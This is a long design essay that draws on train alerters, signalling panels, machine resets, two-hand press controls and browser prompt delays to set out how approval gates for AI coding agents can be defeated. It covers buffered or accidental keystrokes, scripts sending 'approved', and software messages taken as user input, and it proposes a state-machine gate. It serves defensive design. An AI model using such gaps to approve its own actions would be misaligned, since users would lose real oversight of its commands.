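The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) explains the fault. American trains have to sound a long-long-short-long pattern on the horn before public road crossings, so many locomotives have a sequencer that plays the pattern automatically after the driver operates a switch, often a foot pedal. Sounding the horn counts as activity and restarts the alerter's timer, which makes sense when the driver is working the horn by hand. On one series of 40 locomotives, however,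 every blast restarted the timer, including those the sequencer produced on its own, so one push of a pedal could keep the alerter quiet for as long as the sequencer ran.

On the southbound train, the driver started the sequencer nearly five minutes before the collision, and it ran for just over four minutes. During that time he changed the throttle once but took no action after passing the signal that warned of the stop ahead. The regulator identified two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded and, if nobody answered, applied the brakes. He switched the sequencer off 44 seconds before impact, but the alerter's cycle at that speed was 53 seconds, so it had no time to activate again.

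The crash destroyed the recorder on the leading locomotive, so investigators relied on a recorder and a camera from another locomotive in the train. The regulator couldn't rule out that the driver had been resetting the alerter by hand, and it couldn't establish that an alarm would have prevented the collision. But tests on a locomotive from the same series confirmed that each automatic blast restarted the timer.

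Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2016) reports the NTSB's final finding that the driver and conductor had probably been asleep, mainly because of irregular work schedules and sleep apnoea. The board also blamed the industry's slow adoption of automatic train control and the horn's effect on the alerter. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, had said in ISHN, a safety trade magazine, that the alerters were "acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs".

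The regulator's rule already required direct action by the driver to restart the timer. Moving the horn handle counted, but the later blasts of a sequencer did not. The rule did not yet apply to locomotives of this age, which had until January 2017 to comply. Union Pacific modified its 40 locomotives, and the regulator urged other freight railroads to check theirs.

An approval gate can have the same fault. If it accepts any message containing "approved", a script written to save the user time could send one, and the log would suggest that a person had been present. Nobody set out to defeat the alerter on the Hoxie locomotives. The designers had included the sequencer for convenience and wired it to a signal that used to come only from a person's hand.

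### A simulator study that found no habituation

Drivers' responses to an alarm might weaken after they have answered it thousands of times, as people's responses to computer security warnings do. In a pilot study funded by the Federal Railroad Administration, Ozdemir and colleagues looked for this effect in nine experienced drivers. Each driver ran a freight train along the same 300-mile route for four to six hours in a full-size locomotive simulator. The researchers used the first driver's session to check the set-up and analysed the other eight.

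The researchers played new tones at intervals during the run to tell habituation from tiredness, since an unfamiliar sound should restore a habituated response but not a tired one. They asked the drivers to press a separate button when they heard a new tone. They then compared how quickly drivers answered the alerter just before and just after each new tone. Habituated drivers should have answered faster after the tone than before it.

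The drivers acknowledged every alerter before it applied the brakes, taking 3.66 seconds on average across 288 responses. The last response before a new tone took 3.52 seconds on average and the first one after it took 3.75, whereas habituation to the old tone would be expected to make the first response to the new one faster. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported no evidence of habituation.

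The result is weak evidence that drivers don't become habituated, mostly for reasons that Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was only eight drivers. They drove an unfamiliar route under partly unfamiliar rules while researchers watched, and several said they were more attentive than at work. Drivers could also unintentionally hear, over the radio, a laptop's reminder tones meant for the experimenter, usually ten or more per session. In some sessions this doubled the number of unfamiliar sounds, so there may not have been enough time between them for habituation to develop.

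The study has two further problems. The simulator's alerter began with a silent five-second countdown on a screen, and only then sounded an alarm. If the researchers started timing at the beginning of the countdown, as their description suggests, an average response time of 3.66 seconds means that drivers usually responded before the alarm sounded. The study would then have mostly timed responses to a display, although it was about habituation to sounds. The drivers also had an average of 17.5 years' experience, so any habituation to alerters could have set in long before the study, and a few more hours in the simulator would add little to it.

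The study also treated slower responses as the sign of habituation, whereas McLeod and colleagues took very fast responses as a sign that drivers were cancelling without thinking. Both interpretations are reasonable, because a person who has stopped noticing an alarm will be slow to answer and one who answers by reflex will be quick. Response time alone is therefore a poor guide to attention, which matters for anyone planning to log it at an AI gate. Ozdemir and colleagues recommend repeating the study on real locomotives, with drivers on their usual routes.

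### From a moved control to an understood warning

A registered response is evidence that an input changed. It doesn't establish that a person changed it, or that the person understood what they were responding to. At Hoxie, the alerter could restart without anybody touching a control. At Sugar Valley, a person probably did touch one, but may have been asleep. The driver at Watford Junction acknowledged two warnings and still didn't brake.

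Each gap needs its own remedy. Designers can stop a machine from supplying the response by counting only a direct movement of the driver's hand or foot, as the American rule does. They need something more to show that the driver is awake, such as the cognitive alerter that was never built. Between 2022 and 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration sponsored simulator tests of systems that monitor the driver's state directly. But an alert driver can still misread a signal, so even perfect sleep detection would not address the mode errors that McLeod and colleagues describe.

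In the late 1960s, British Railways' Southern Region began testing a system between Southampton and Bournemouth that required drivers to identify a signal rather than just acknowledge a warning. The region's trains ran close together, often under double yellow signals, and managers feared that drivers who cancelled one warning after another would do the same at a red. In the new system, an indicator in the cab repeated the colour of the next signal, and for anything other than green the driver had to press the matching button. If the driver pressed the wrong button or none, the brakes came on.

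*Automatic Warning System (AWS)* judges that this greatly reduced the risk of subconscious cancellation, although it gives no figures from the trial. The design has an advantage over a single button, because a driver who pressed "double yellow" out of habit at a red signal would stop the train. Pressing the correct button still wouldn't prove that the driver intended to brake, since people can also learn to match a colour to a button without thinking about what the colour means. Development ended in 1975, when the British Railways Board told the region to install standard AWS.

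Britain eventually stopped relying on drivers' acknowledgements in the most dangerous cases. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which railways began to install widely in 2000, brakes a train that passes a protected red signal without authority or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has already acknowledged a warning. The train may still pass the signal, but TPWS is designed to stop it before it reaches the point where it could hit another train.

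Even after TPWS stops a train, the driver has to understand why it stopped. On the standard control panel, the driver acknowledges TPWS braking with the same button as an AWS warning. According to RSSB's handbook, a driver who waits a minute or more before pressing it may be confused about the cause. In one of the 20 scenarios from McLeod and colleagues, a driver passes a red signal and TPWS stops the train. The driver misses the TPWS light, assumes that AWS has braked for no reason, resets the equipment and sets off again. A later version of the panel has separate labelled buttons for the different causes and plays a recorded message telling the driver to contact the signaller.

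## Railway and machine controls that ignore early input

Published descriptions of Britain's Automatic Warning System don't make clear whether a press counts if it comes before the horn. For some other railway and factory controls, engineers wrote explicit rules about when an input counts. These designs handle early presses, held buttons and taped-down buttons well, but they all still accept a well-timed press from a person who isn't looking.

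### A route request that lasts one second

To send a train through a junction, a signaller sets a route, which means moving the points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another), locking them, and clearing the signal where the route begins. Transport for NSW's *Signalling Control Systems* (2011), a specification for railways in New South Wales, describes a panel on which the signaller requests a route by pressing two buttons, one for each end. The interlocking, the logic that keeps conflicting movements apart, refuses the request if a conflicting route is already set or if the points are locked in the wrong position.

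The panel uses relays, which are electrically operated switches, and they work in this order:

1. The signaller presses the button at the start of the route. A relay registers it, and a light in the button begins to flash.
2. The signaller presses the button at the end of the route. Another relay registers that, and a timer starts.
3. Both relays stay on for about one second while the interlocking checks whether the route is available.
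4. If it is available, the interlocking sets the route and the light turns steady. The route then holds itself in place.
5. If it isn't, both relays switch off at the end of the second and the light goes out. The signaller has to press both buttons again when the conflict has gone.

Non-storage is the rule that a request made when it cannot be granted is discarded and must be made again. Transport for NSW requires it of every circuit that selects points, however the signaller operates them. The relay description covers only existing installations, but the general rule is not limited to them.

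The one-second period is there for the equipment, because the route locking needs time to take effect. Holding the end button down doesn't extend the period, because the relay for the start of the route still switches off. The panel won't treat the held button as the start of a new route until the signaller releases it. The panel also registers only one button at a time, so a jammed button should block the others rather than set routes by itself.

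Suppose a signalling panel stored requests that it could not yet carry out. At 10:00 a signaller asks for a route while another train is crossing the junction. The panel keeps the request, and at 10:04, when the junction is free, it moves the points and clears the signal. If a track worker has phoned in the meantime to ask for access to the line, the signaller has to remember to cancel the waiting request. On a non-storage panel, the signal stays red unless the signaller acts again. An approval gate would behave like the storing panel if someone approved an agent's command, the command failed because another job had locked the database, and the software kept the approval and retried the command 20 minutes later.

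Non-storage makes some extra work for the signaller, and an obvious way round it is to press the two buttons repeatedly until the route sets, which amounts to storing the request by hand. The panel would respond to the last of these rapid presses exactly as it would to a press made after a careful look at the track diagram.

The one-second limit also starts only with the end button. The specification gives no limit for the start button, so a request apparently stays open until the signaller completes it or pulls the button to cancel it. If a signaller forgets a half-finished request and doesn't notice the flashing light, the next button they press will count as the end of that route rather than the start of another.

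Once the route has locked, its signal clears only if the track ahead is free. If it isn't, the circuits appear to let the signal clear later, when the train ahead moves off, without another press. So the panel discards requests for routes it can't set, but the signal for a route it has set may clear later. In the meantime, the interlocking blocks conflicting routes, and the signaller can cancel the route.

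### A train detector that flickers

A short-lived request can still coincide with a false reading. The interlocking detects trains with track circuits, which pass a current through the rails to a relay. A train's wheels short the circuit and the relay drops out, which marks the track as occupied. Transport for NSW explains that when a train is passing over points on the requested route, the security of those points depends entirely on that relay staying down. The relay can "bob", or pick up briefly as though the train had gone. If it did so during the second that a request was live, the points would start to move under the train.

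The relays that pass the track reading to the points wait one second before they report the track as clear, so a clear reading that lasts less than a second never reaches the points. A separate timer for each set of points adds a further stage of protection.

The non-storage rule shortens the time during which a false reading can set off a request, and the delay blocks short flickers within that time. Suppose a long freight train takes 60 seconds to cross a set of points, and the signaller requests a conflicting route just as it arrives. A panel that stored the request would be exposed to a false reading for all 60 seconds, while a non-storage panel is exposed for only one. If flickers come at random, the non-storage rule cuts the chance that one coincides with an active request by a factor of about 60. The delay would help a storing panel too, but a flicker longer than the delay could still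 set off the stored request.

Software that checks a condition at a single instant has a similar weakness. If an agent is allowed to run a command only when no other job is using a database, the check may pass in the brief gap between two jobs. Requiring the condition to hold for some time before an approval can take effect would filter out such gaps.

Signallers can also move points individually, with a key that has left, centre and right positions. To change the points over, the signaller turns the key to the centre, waits for a light that shows the points are free, and then turns the key the rest of the way. The relay that detects free points works only with the key in the centre. If the signaller turns the key too early, the points won't move after the train has gone until the signaller returns the key to the centre and tries again. The light gives the signaller something to check before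 completing the turn, but a signaller who knows the usual delay could turn the key without looking at it.

### One request for each train, or for many

On the New South Wales panel, a request normally clears a signal for one train. After the train passes, a relay holds the signal at stop until the route has returned to normal and the signaller has set it again. Without that relay, the signal could clear for the next train based on a decision about the previous one.

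The panel also has an "auto" button for lines where successive trains take the same route, so the signaller does not have to repeat the request for each one. Pressing it gives standing permission for the signals it covers to clear again after each train passes. The button works only if the signaller has already set every route concerned in the normal way, and the interlocking still checks the track and conflicting routes before each train. Pulling the button returns the signals to manual control, but any signal already clear stays clear.

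The auto button is therefore much safer than a permission whose conditions nobody rechecks. It works because the interlocking can check nearly everything that matters to the next train. An agent's standing permission is harder to make safe this way when only the user knows the important facts.

### An acknowledgement given in advance

On the Chicago & North Western Railway in the 1950s, drivers had to acknowledge a signal before the equipment reacted to it, whereas British drivers acknowledge a warning after the horn sounds. *The North Western Installs Automatic Train-Stop System*, a 1953 article in the trade magazine *Railway Signaling and Communications*, describes the equipment on 235 miles of line between Chicago and Wyeville, Wisconsin, where some passenger trains ran at up to 100 mph.

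The railway placed an inductor, a coil on an iron core, beside the track about 80 feet before each signal. When the signal was fully clear, the coil's circuit was closed and had no material effect on a passing locomotive. Otherwise the circuit was open, and a receiver on the locomotive triggered the brakes unless the driver already had an acknowledging lever in position. At 100 mph a train covered those 80 feet in just over half a second, so the driver had to read the signal from much further back.

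The North Western system demands more of drivers than AWS in one respect, because no sound prompts them to acknowledge a signal, whereas an AWS driver can silence the horn by reacting to it. If a North Western driver fails to notice a yellow signal and so doesn't touch the lever, the system stops the train. A whistle sounds briefly when the locomotive passes the inductor, but only to confirm that the acknowledgement has worked. The driver then returns the lever to its normal position.

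Because the system accepts the lever in advance, a driver could tie it down and never be stopped again. To prevent this, the designers added a timer that starts when the driver operates the lever. After 15 seconds, a contact opens and cuts the current to the brake valve, and the brakes come on whether or not there is a signal nearby. The valve needs current to keep the brakes off, so a failure of that supply would also stop the train.

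The limit is a time, so the distance it allows depends on speed. In 15 seconds a train covers 2,200 feet at 100 mph and 660 feet at 30 mph. Within that distance, the driver can use the lever to acknowledge a signal even if a curve or fog still hides it. The equipment also treats all signals other than fully clear the same way. If a driver acknowledges a yellow signal and it turns red before the train reaches the inductor, the earlier acknowledgement still keeps the brakes from applying.

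The published circuits don't penalise a driver for operating the lever at a clear signal either. The equipment would never stop a driver who operated it at every signal and released it within 15 seconds each time. There is no horn to trigger the action by reflex, but the sight of the next signal post could come to trigger it.

Acknowledging the warning after the brakes have come on doesn't release them. The driver has to operate a separate reset device, and its clockwork delays the release by one minute on a passenger train and two on a freight train, which is long enough for the train to stop.

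Before every run, the driver tested the time limit by holding the lever for more than 15 seconds and checking that the brakes came on. The driver then ran the locomotive over two iron plates, 50 feet apart, which at low speed had the same effect as the inductor of a signal that wasn't clear. At the first plate, the driver acknowledged and listened for the whistle. At the second, the driver did nothing, and the brakes were supposed to stop the locomotive. Each time an approval gate's software changes, a developer could test the same three cases: a valid acknowledgement, a missing one and a held one.

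### Resetting a machine after a guard has stopped it

Factory machines often stop when someone opens a guard door or crosses a light beam. If a machine restarted as soon as the door closed or the beam cleared, it could injure someone still inside. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, therefore provides for a manual reset where the risk assessment calls for one.

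DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), a paper from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, quotes the standard's requirements for a manual reset. The reset must have its own hand-operated device and be a deliberate act. It may work only if all the safety functions and guards are working. It must not start any movement, only allow the controls to accept a separate start command. Restarting therefore takes two decisions, and an accidental press of the reset button doesn't by itself move the machine.

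According to DGUV, resets are needed in practice for guard doors, and for light curtains and pressure mats that a person can pass and then stand behind. The sensors no longer detect a person standing there, so someone has to look to confirm that the area is empty. PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, part of the documentation for an industrial control platform, lists a requirement to put the reset control where its user has an unlimited view of the zone. This placement doesn't ensure that the user looks. The fourth edition of the standard, published in 2023, also restricts remote access by default, so that nobody can endanger an unnoticed person from a distance.

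### Press or release

If a controller checked only whether the reset button was down, someone could defeat it by taping the button down. The reset would then happen when the guard cleared, even with nobody there. Machine builders prevent this with an edge-triggered input, which responds only when the button is pressed or released, not while it stays down.

Earlier editions of the standard accepted a reset only when the operator released the button. DGUV examined each possible fault to see whether accepting a press would work as well. In the comparison below, "waiting" means the guard has stopped the machine and the controller is ready for a reset.

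| Fault | Reset on press | Reset on release |
|---|---|---|
| Button jams or stays down | The press can cause one reset. The controller detects the fault the next time the guard trips, if it first checks that the button is up. | No reset while the button is down. If it comes free while the controller is waiting, that causes a reset. |
| Short circuit before the controller is waiting | No reset, if the controller makes the same check. | No reset from the short circuit alone. |
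| Short circuit while the controller is waiting | An unwanted reset. | No reset from the short circuit alone, but a wire that then breaks can cause one. |
| Broken wire, button up | No reset. | No reset. |
| Brief electrical pulse while the controller is waiting | Can cause an unwanted reset. | Can cause an unwanted reset. |

Taping the button down in advance does not reset a release-triggered controller, or a press-triggered one that checks for a stuck button. On a simple release-triggered circuit, however, peeling off the tape while the controller is waiting has the same effect as a deliberate reset.

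DGUV concluded that press-triggered and release-triggered resets are both acceptable, and that the quality of the fault detection matters more than the choice between them. Its analysis slightly favours release, because a single short circuit at the wrong moment resets a press-triggered machine, whereas a release-triggered one needs a second fault. DGUV says designers can rule out the short circuit by protecting the cable. Stray pulses can cause false resets in both designs, so it calls for filtering in hardware or software.

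DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the standard's 2023 edition now calls for a monitored signal change, to prevent foreseeable misuse, and that either a press or a release is suitable. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year transition that began in May 2024, so the previous edition remains usable in Europe until May 2027. ISO's 2026 draft of the standard's second part still refers to the 2023 edition of the first part.

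### When the operator presses too soon

The fault analysis deals mainly with buttons and wires that fail. Pressing a working button too soon requires a separate rule, and two manufacturers' products show how such a rule can work.

ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* describes a block of safety software for pressure-sensitive mats. When someone steps on the mat, the block switches off its safety output. Until the mat clears, it checks that the reset signal is off. If the signal is on, the block reports an error, and the operator has to release the button to clear it. Once the mat is clear, the block waits for a new press. A person who presses the button early and holds it therefore doesn't get a reset when the mat clears, and the error code can show why.

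If a release-triggered control checked only for the release, an operator could press the button while the guard was still open, hold it, and let go when the guard closed. PLCnext avoids this by requiring a press and then a release, both after its reset block is ready. An early press shouldn't count, even if the operator releases the button after the block is ready, because the block hasn't registered a new press. On AWS, the same rule would make a press before the horn ineffective.

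PLCnext's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* show that the block can also monitor how long the operator holds the button. In principle, a minimum time would exclude brief electrical pulses and a maximum would detect a jammed button, much as the 15-second limit detects a tied lever.

The ABB block also has an automatic reset setting, which resets the block when the mat clears, without waiting for a button press. The safeguards on the button then have no effect. This may be safe with a small mat that nobody can stand behind, but with a large one, nobody would be responsible for checking that the area behind it is clear.

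### Two hands on a power press

A mechanical power press drives a heavy slide down onto a workpiece, often close to the operator's hands. One way to protect them is to require both hands on the controls. Hauke and colleagues define a two-hand control as one in which two input signals must together start and maintain the output. *Mechanical power presses*, a rule from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, adds several timing conditions.

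On a press whose clutch can disengage partway through a stroke, the operator presses both buttons of a two-hand control to start the slide descending. If the operator takes a hand off either button while the die is closing, the slide stops. On controls made and installed since 31 August 1971, the operator must release every button after an interruption before the stroke can resume. If the stroke finishes normally and the operator is still holding the buttons, an antirepeat feature prevents a second stroke.

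Requiring the operator to release both buttons before resuming a stroke matters because they may have interrupted it for a reason. An operator who lifts one hand to straighten a crooked piece of metal still has the other on its button. If putting the first hand back were enough to resume, a slight touch could bring the slide down during the correction. Releasing both buttons makes the operator decide again whether to start the stroke.

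A press with a full-revolution clutch can't call a stroke back once the clutch has engaged. Here the operator only trips the press with both hands, and can then reach into the die before it closes. The rule therefore sets a minimum distance between the buttons and the die, based on a hand speed of 63 inches per second:

distance = 63 × T

For a press that can stop, T is the stopping time in seconds. With a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the buttons must be more than 12.6 inches away. For a full-revolution clutch, T is the longest time the die can take to close after the trip:

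T = (1/2 + 1/n) × time for one revolution

Here n is the number of points per revolution at which the clutch can engage. The term 1/n covers the wait for the next engaging point, and the 1/2 covers the time the die takes to close. At 120 revolutions a minute, each revolution takes half a second. With one engaging point, T is 0.75 seconds and the distance is about 47 inches, while four engaging points reduce the distance to about 24 inches. When nobody can cancel an action, the protection has to last from when the control accepts the input until the action is over. An approval gate for an irreversible command has to cover the same period, but it has no equivalent of moving the buttons further away.

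An operator with a hand on each button of a two-hand control can't also have a hand in the die, even while daydreaming. The input is therefore evidence that the main danger is absent, which is a major advantage over the other designs. A computer prompt that required two keys at once would show only where the user's hands were, not whether the command was safe to run.

Pressing both buttons shows only where that operator's hands are, so OSHA requires a separate pair of controls for each operator when several work at one press. The slide moves only while all of them are pressing. To protect a passer-by, who has no controls, Hauke and colleagues give the example of a light curtain that interrupts a two-hand closing movement when a second person reaches into the danger zone.

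Some presses also have a continuous mode, in which the slide keeps making strokes without a new decision for each one. To start it, the operator must take a further action or decision in addition to turning the selector to "Continuous". This prevents someone who expects a single stroke from starting a continuous run by mistake. Like the signaller's auto button, it makes a standing permission harder to give than a single approval.

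### Two readings of a taped-down button

An operator who tapes down one button can press the second with one hand, leaving the other hand free near the die. The rule requires "concurrent" use of both hands, and OSHA has explained that word in two incompatible ways.

Shay (1977), replying for OSHA to a press manufacturer, wrote that "concurrent" meant using both hands and didn't refer to simultaneity or any other aspect of timing. The rule therefore didn't require a feature that stops a press from running with a button taped down, although taping a button down did violate it. Shay added that presses without such a feature weren't necessarily safe, particularly if the controls were within arm's reach of the die. In that case OSHA might cite the employer under the more general duty in the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

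OSHA (1992) told an insurance company's engineer that a press operator had to push both buttons within "a small fraction of a second" of each other. If the control is adjusted to this rule, taping down one button should keep the machine from running, because the two buttons can no longer be pushed together. The engineer had asked about a press in continuous mode, but OSHA applied the explanation to all mechanical power presses.

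The 1977 interpretation treats tape as misconduct that the employer must prevent, while the 1992 interpretation requires the machine to reject it as an input. The later interpretation gives better protection because it doesn't depend on a supervisor spotting the tape, but it is hard to derive from the word "concurrent", and the letter gives no exact time limit. OSHA's standard note on both letters says that the agency's interpretations can't create additional obligations for employers, but a manufacturer would still be wise to build to the 1992 version.

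Approval by two people can fail in the same way. If one of two required approvers has a script that accepts every request, the other can approve an action alone, like an operator working the press with one button taped down. Requiring both to answer within a fraction of a second of each other would make no sense, because they are supposed to check separately. The useful part of the 1992 rule is that neither input may already be in place when the other arrives. For an approval gate, each person's answer should count only if they give it after the request appears.

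### What still gets through

Timing rules can show that an input is new and that it came when the equipment was ready for it, but none of the rules in the table can show that the person looked at the signal, the danger zone or the die.

| Control | What it rejects | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Route panel with non-storage | A request for a route that isn't available, and a held button used to prolong it | Repeated pressing until the route sets, and a well-timed request from a signaller who hasn't looked at the diagram |
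| North Western train stop | A lever held or tied for more than 15 seconds, and a late acknowledgement | An acknowledgement up to 15 seconds early, and a well-timed one from a driver who works the lever at every signal without reading it |
| Edge-triggered reset that checks for a stuck button | A taped-down button, and a press held from before the guard clears | Some stray electrical pulses, and a well-timed press by someone who hasn't looked into the danger zone |
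| Two-hand control with antirepeat, on OSHA's 1992 reading | One-handed operation, a taped-down button, and a second stroke from buttons still held | A stroke while another person's hand is in the die, and a well-timed press by an operator who isn't looking |

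## Software prompts that discard early clicks and keystrokes

The reset button on a factory machine has only one function, but a computer's Enter key sends messages, runs searches and starts new lines, and in some coding agents it also approves the pending action. People can therefore approve an action while trying to do something else. Web browsers have had this problem for more than twenty years, and their sensitive prompts now typically ignore input for the first half-second or second after appearing.

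### How an answer arrives before the prompt

A terminal stores typed characters in a buffer until a program reads them. If the user types "y" and Enter while an agent's software is busy, and the software next reads input for an approval prompt, it takes those characters as the answer, even though the user typed them before the prompt appeared.

A double click can do the same thing if the first click opens a prompt and the second lands on its "Accept" button. Keyboards also repeat held keys, so someone who holds Enter slightly too long can send several more Enters to whatever appears next. When an agent asks for one approval after another, a user who answers at a steady pace can easily press once too often and approve a prompt that has just appeared.

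Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported accidentally approving or cancelling the agent's actions. In *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, a user was about to send a message when the agent asked to check out files, which can overwrite current work with an older version. The Enter meant for the message approved the request, and the user had to recreate a file. *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog* describes the same accident during a search, and Cursor's staff replied that they knew about this class of problem. In *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command*, Eugen pressed Command and Enter to send a message and cancelled a command that should have run. These reports don't show how often such accidents happen.

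Some users want early keystrokes to reach a new window. In *delay in popup causes keystrokes to go to editor*, a programmer complained that a code editor no longer held keystrokes typed while a search box was opening. But that programmer had asked for the search box and knew what would appear, whereas a user can't predict when an agent's prompt will open.

### Firefox's delay

Websites can deliberately time a prompt to catch input meant for something else (Mozilla, *File action dialog tampering*, 2008). Firefox defends against this by adding a delay before users can accept the prompt. Ruderman described the problem in *Race conditions in security dialogs* (2004), and at the time Firefox kept the "Install" button disabled for three seconds. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, later cut the delay to two seconds and then to one.

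In *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, the Mozilla engineer Andrew Swan (2017) passed on a colleague's explanation that the delay has to begin after the prompt appears. The colleague reasoned that the delay covers reaction time, and users can't start reacting until they see the prompt. He or she called the old two-second delay "ridiculous" but worried that 500 ms, the delay for permission pop-ups, was too short, and preferred 1,000 ms for both.

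These numbers are mostly engineers' judgements. In *What should we do about security.notification_enable_delay?*, MattN found it hard to click a pop-up in under 200 ms, even when trying to with the cursor already in position. A delay of 500 ms is therefore well above the fastest deliberate click, and 1,000 ms allows more time for someone surprised by the prompt. Tenable's configuration guide *6.12 Set Delay for Enabling Security Sensitive Dialog Boxes* recommends 2,000 ms to help prevent people from accidentally installing malicious software. Ruderman thought that finding the shortest safe delay would take experiments in which people were distracted by a complicated task.

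Mozilla's source code for security dialogs disables the buttons when a dialog opens and enables them after a delay. If the dialog loses focus, the code disables the buttons again and restarts the delay when the user returns. Otherwise, the delay could run out while another window covered the dialog. Holding a key down doesn't bypass the delay, because each repeated keystroke restarts it until the user releases a key.

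Mozilla's source code for permission pop-ups leaves the buttons looking normal but discards an early click and restarts the delay. A click on a pop-up in an inactive window only brings that window to the front. If the browser is switching to full screen, the code adds 2,000 ms to the delay to protect against misdirected clicks, so a pop-up with a 500 ms delay accepts nothing for 2,500 ms.

Restarting the delay after every early click meant that someone who kept clicking quickly could never close the pop-up. Mozilla's tests now check that early clicks extend the delay by at most 20 times its length, or ten seconds for a 500 ms delay. Developers can also exempt a refusal button from the delay. Swan's colleague had said this was acceptable, since refusing by accident is the safer mistake.

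Firefox has also had trouble measuring the delay. In 2013, more than half the reports reaching Mozilla showed users clicking within 200 ms. Some reports came from one of Mozilla's automated testing tools, but even in the beta version, about 1.5% of clicks appeared to come within 50 ms. MattN suspected faulty timing and turned the delay off in that beta while working on a fix. One possible fault was a missing start time, which would have made the comparison fail and let the click through. If the start time is missing, Firefox now assumes the delay has just begun and rejects the click.

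### Chromium's double-click rule

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, bases its delay on the timing of a double click instead of reaction time. Chromium's *Add double-click protection to bubbles* explains that the second click can land on "Accept" in a permission prompt before the user has time to read it. The browser therefore ignores clicks and touches for one double-click interval after the prompt appears. Chromium's timing code (2011) sets this interval to 500 ms, except on Windows, where it follows the user's double-click setting.

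Chromium's input protector (2018) also discards any click that comes within one interval of the click before it, however long the prompt has been open. Someone clicking every 400 ms would be blocked until they paused, but this rule wouldn't block clicks a second apart. The protector always discards repeats from a held key, but developers can choose whether the delay applies to other keystrokes.

The delay restarts when a window the browser is tracking moves, changes size or closes, according to Chromium's window monitor (2023). Any of these can put a button under a cursor the user had aimed at something else. Chromium likewise discards clicks on embedded content from another site if that content has moved recently, because the user probably didn't mean to click there (Zager, *Web-Facing Change PSA*, 2023).

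The order in which the software detects events also matters. When a click switches to another tab, the browser may not register that a prompt there has become visible until after the click. Chromium's notes on the protector therefore say that developers can start the protection shortly before the prompt appears. Firefox had a similar fault on Linux, where it handled the click before detecting that the window had become active, so the delay didn't restart in time.

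### How coding agents handle early input

Crush, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, added a delay to its permission prompt in June 2026. The prompt accepts single letters: "a" approves the action, "d" refuses it, and "s" approves it for the rest of the session. Before then, a user who was typing "use the other file" when the prompt opened could have approved the action for the rest of the session with the "s" in "use".

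Klukas's *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens* makes the permission prompt discard keystrokes until it has received none for 200 ms. After 1,500 ms the prompt accepts keystrokes regardless, so a held key can't block it forever. *Friday patch*, a release note from the developer, Charm, gives the delay as up to 350 ms, which matches neither number in the code.

The quiet period is too short for many typists. At 40 words a minute, a person presses a key about every 300 ms, so the prompt becomes active between keystrokes. Faster typists are protected only until they pause between words or reach the 1,500 ms limit. A held key can also get through. Keyboards usually wait at least a quarter of a second before repeating a key, so if the user presses Enter just before the prompt opens and holds it, the prompt becomes active during that delay and accepts the first repeat as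 an answer.

Updates to other agents have fixed individual faults. Releasebot's *AI Coding Assistants Release Notes* records that an approval prompt in Factory's Droid no longer accepts a key pressed before the prompt appeared. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) describes an August update to Claude Code. Before that update, pressing Shift and Tab in a prompt's comment field could approve an edit and grant permission for the whole session. In June, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from treating messages from scheduled tasks and other software as keyboard input. Those messages could approve a pending action before the change, much as the automatic horn at Hoxie could reset the alerter.

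According to Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, OpenAI's Codex instead keeps each of the agent's questions collapsed until the user opens it, while the agent carries on with other work. Ruderman suggested something similar for browsers in 2004, because a user who opens a prompt on purpose is ready for it and no delay is needed. Codex then queues the answer for the agent. That may be fine for a question about preferences, but a queued approval could take effect after the facts had changed. Vaughan describes the feature only for questions, not for approving commands.

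### A state machine for an approval gate

A state machine is a set of stages with fixed rules for moving between them. The one below combines the browsers' defences with the rule from machine controls that an early press must not count. Its 1,000 ms delay is the longer of the two Mozilla uses.

| State | What the gate does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Fixes the exact action and target, and creates a new identifier for the prompt | Show, when the prompt is ready |
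| Show | Displays the whole action | Clear, once the prompt is on the screen |
| Clear | Discards any input already waiting for the prompt | Release |
| Release | Waits until the user has let go of every key and mouse button | Wait |
| Wait | Runs a 1,000 ms timer and discards any attempt to approve | Armed when the timer ends. An early press sends the gate back to Release. |
| Armed | Accepts one new press that carries the prompt's identifier | Close |
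| Close | Cancels the identifier and passes on the decision | Prepare, for the next action |

If the window loses focus, moves or changes size during Release, Wait or Armed, the gate goes back to Show. The user can refuse at any time once the prompt is visible. If a start time is missing, the gate treats the input as early.

A key press or click doesn't indicate which prompt it answers, so the interface attaches the identifier of the prompt on screen at that moment. This prevents an answer to one prompt from approving the next. The interface attaches identifiers only to input from the user's keyboard or mouse, not to messages from other software.

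The gate has no equivalent of Crush's 1,500 ms limit, so the prompt can keep waiting while the user keeps typing. A browser pop-up that never responds to clicks traps the user, but here the user can always refuse, and the agent stays paused until somebody answers.

The timer can't protect someone who pauses for a second mid-sentence and then resumes typing, so the prompt shouldn't take keyboard focus while the message box contains unsent text. In *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, a Cursor user proposed delaying the prompt until the user sends the message. The gate also has to preserve that text when it clears early input. *UI Bug* reports that approval requests in Google's Antigravity editor erased whatever the user was typing.

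An action should count as shown only when the user can see all of it. In October 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions so that users can't approve an action they can't read in full, even if that's only because the terminal window is too short.

Many terminals report which character was typed but not when the key was released. Some support an extended keyboard protocol that reports releases, but software has to handle the extra messages. OpenAI's record of changes to Codex (2025) shows that its developers turned the protocol on, began receiving key releases that their code wasn't written to handle, and decided to ignore them. Where releases aren't available, the gate can restart its timer after every keystroke. Requiring a full second without a keystroke catches nearly all of the held keys that a 200 ms quiet period misses, because most keyboards start repeating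 a held key in less than a second.

### The database example in milliseconds

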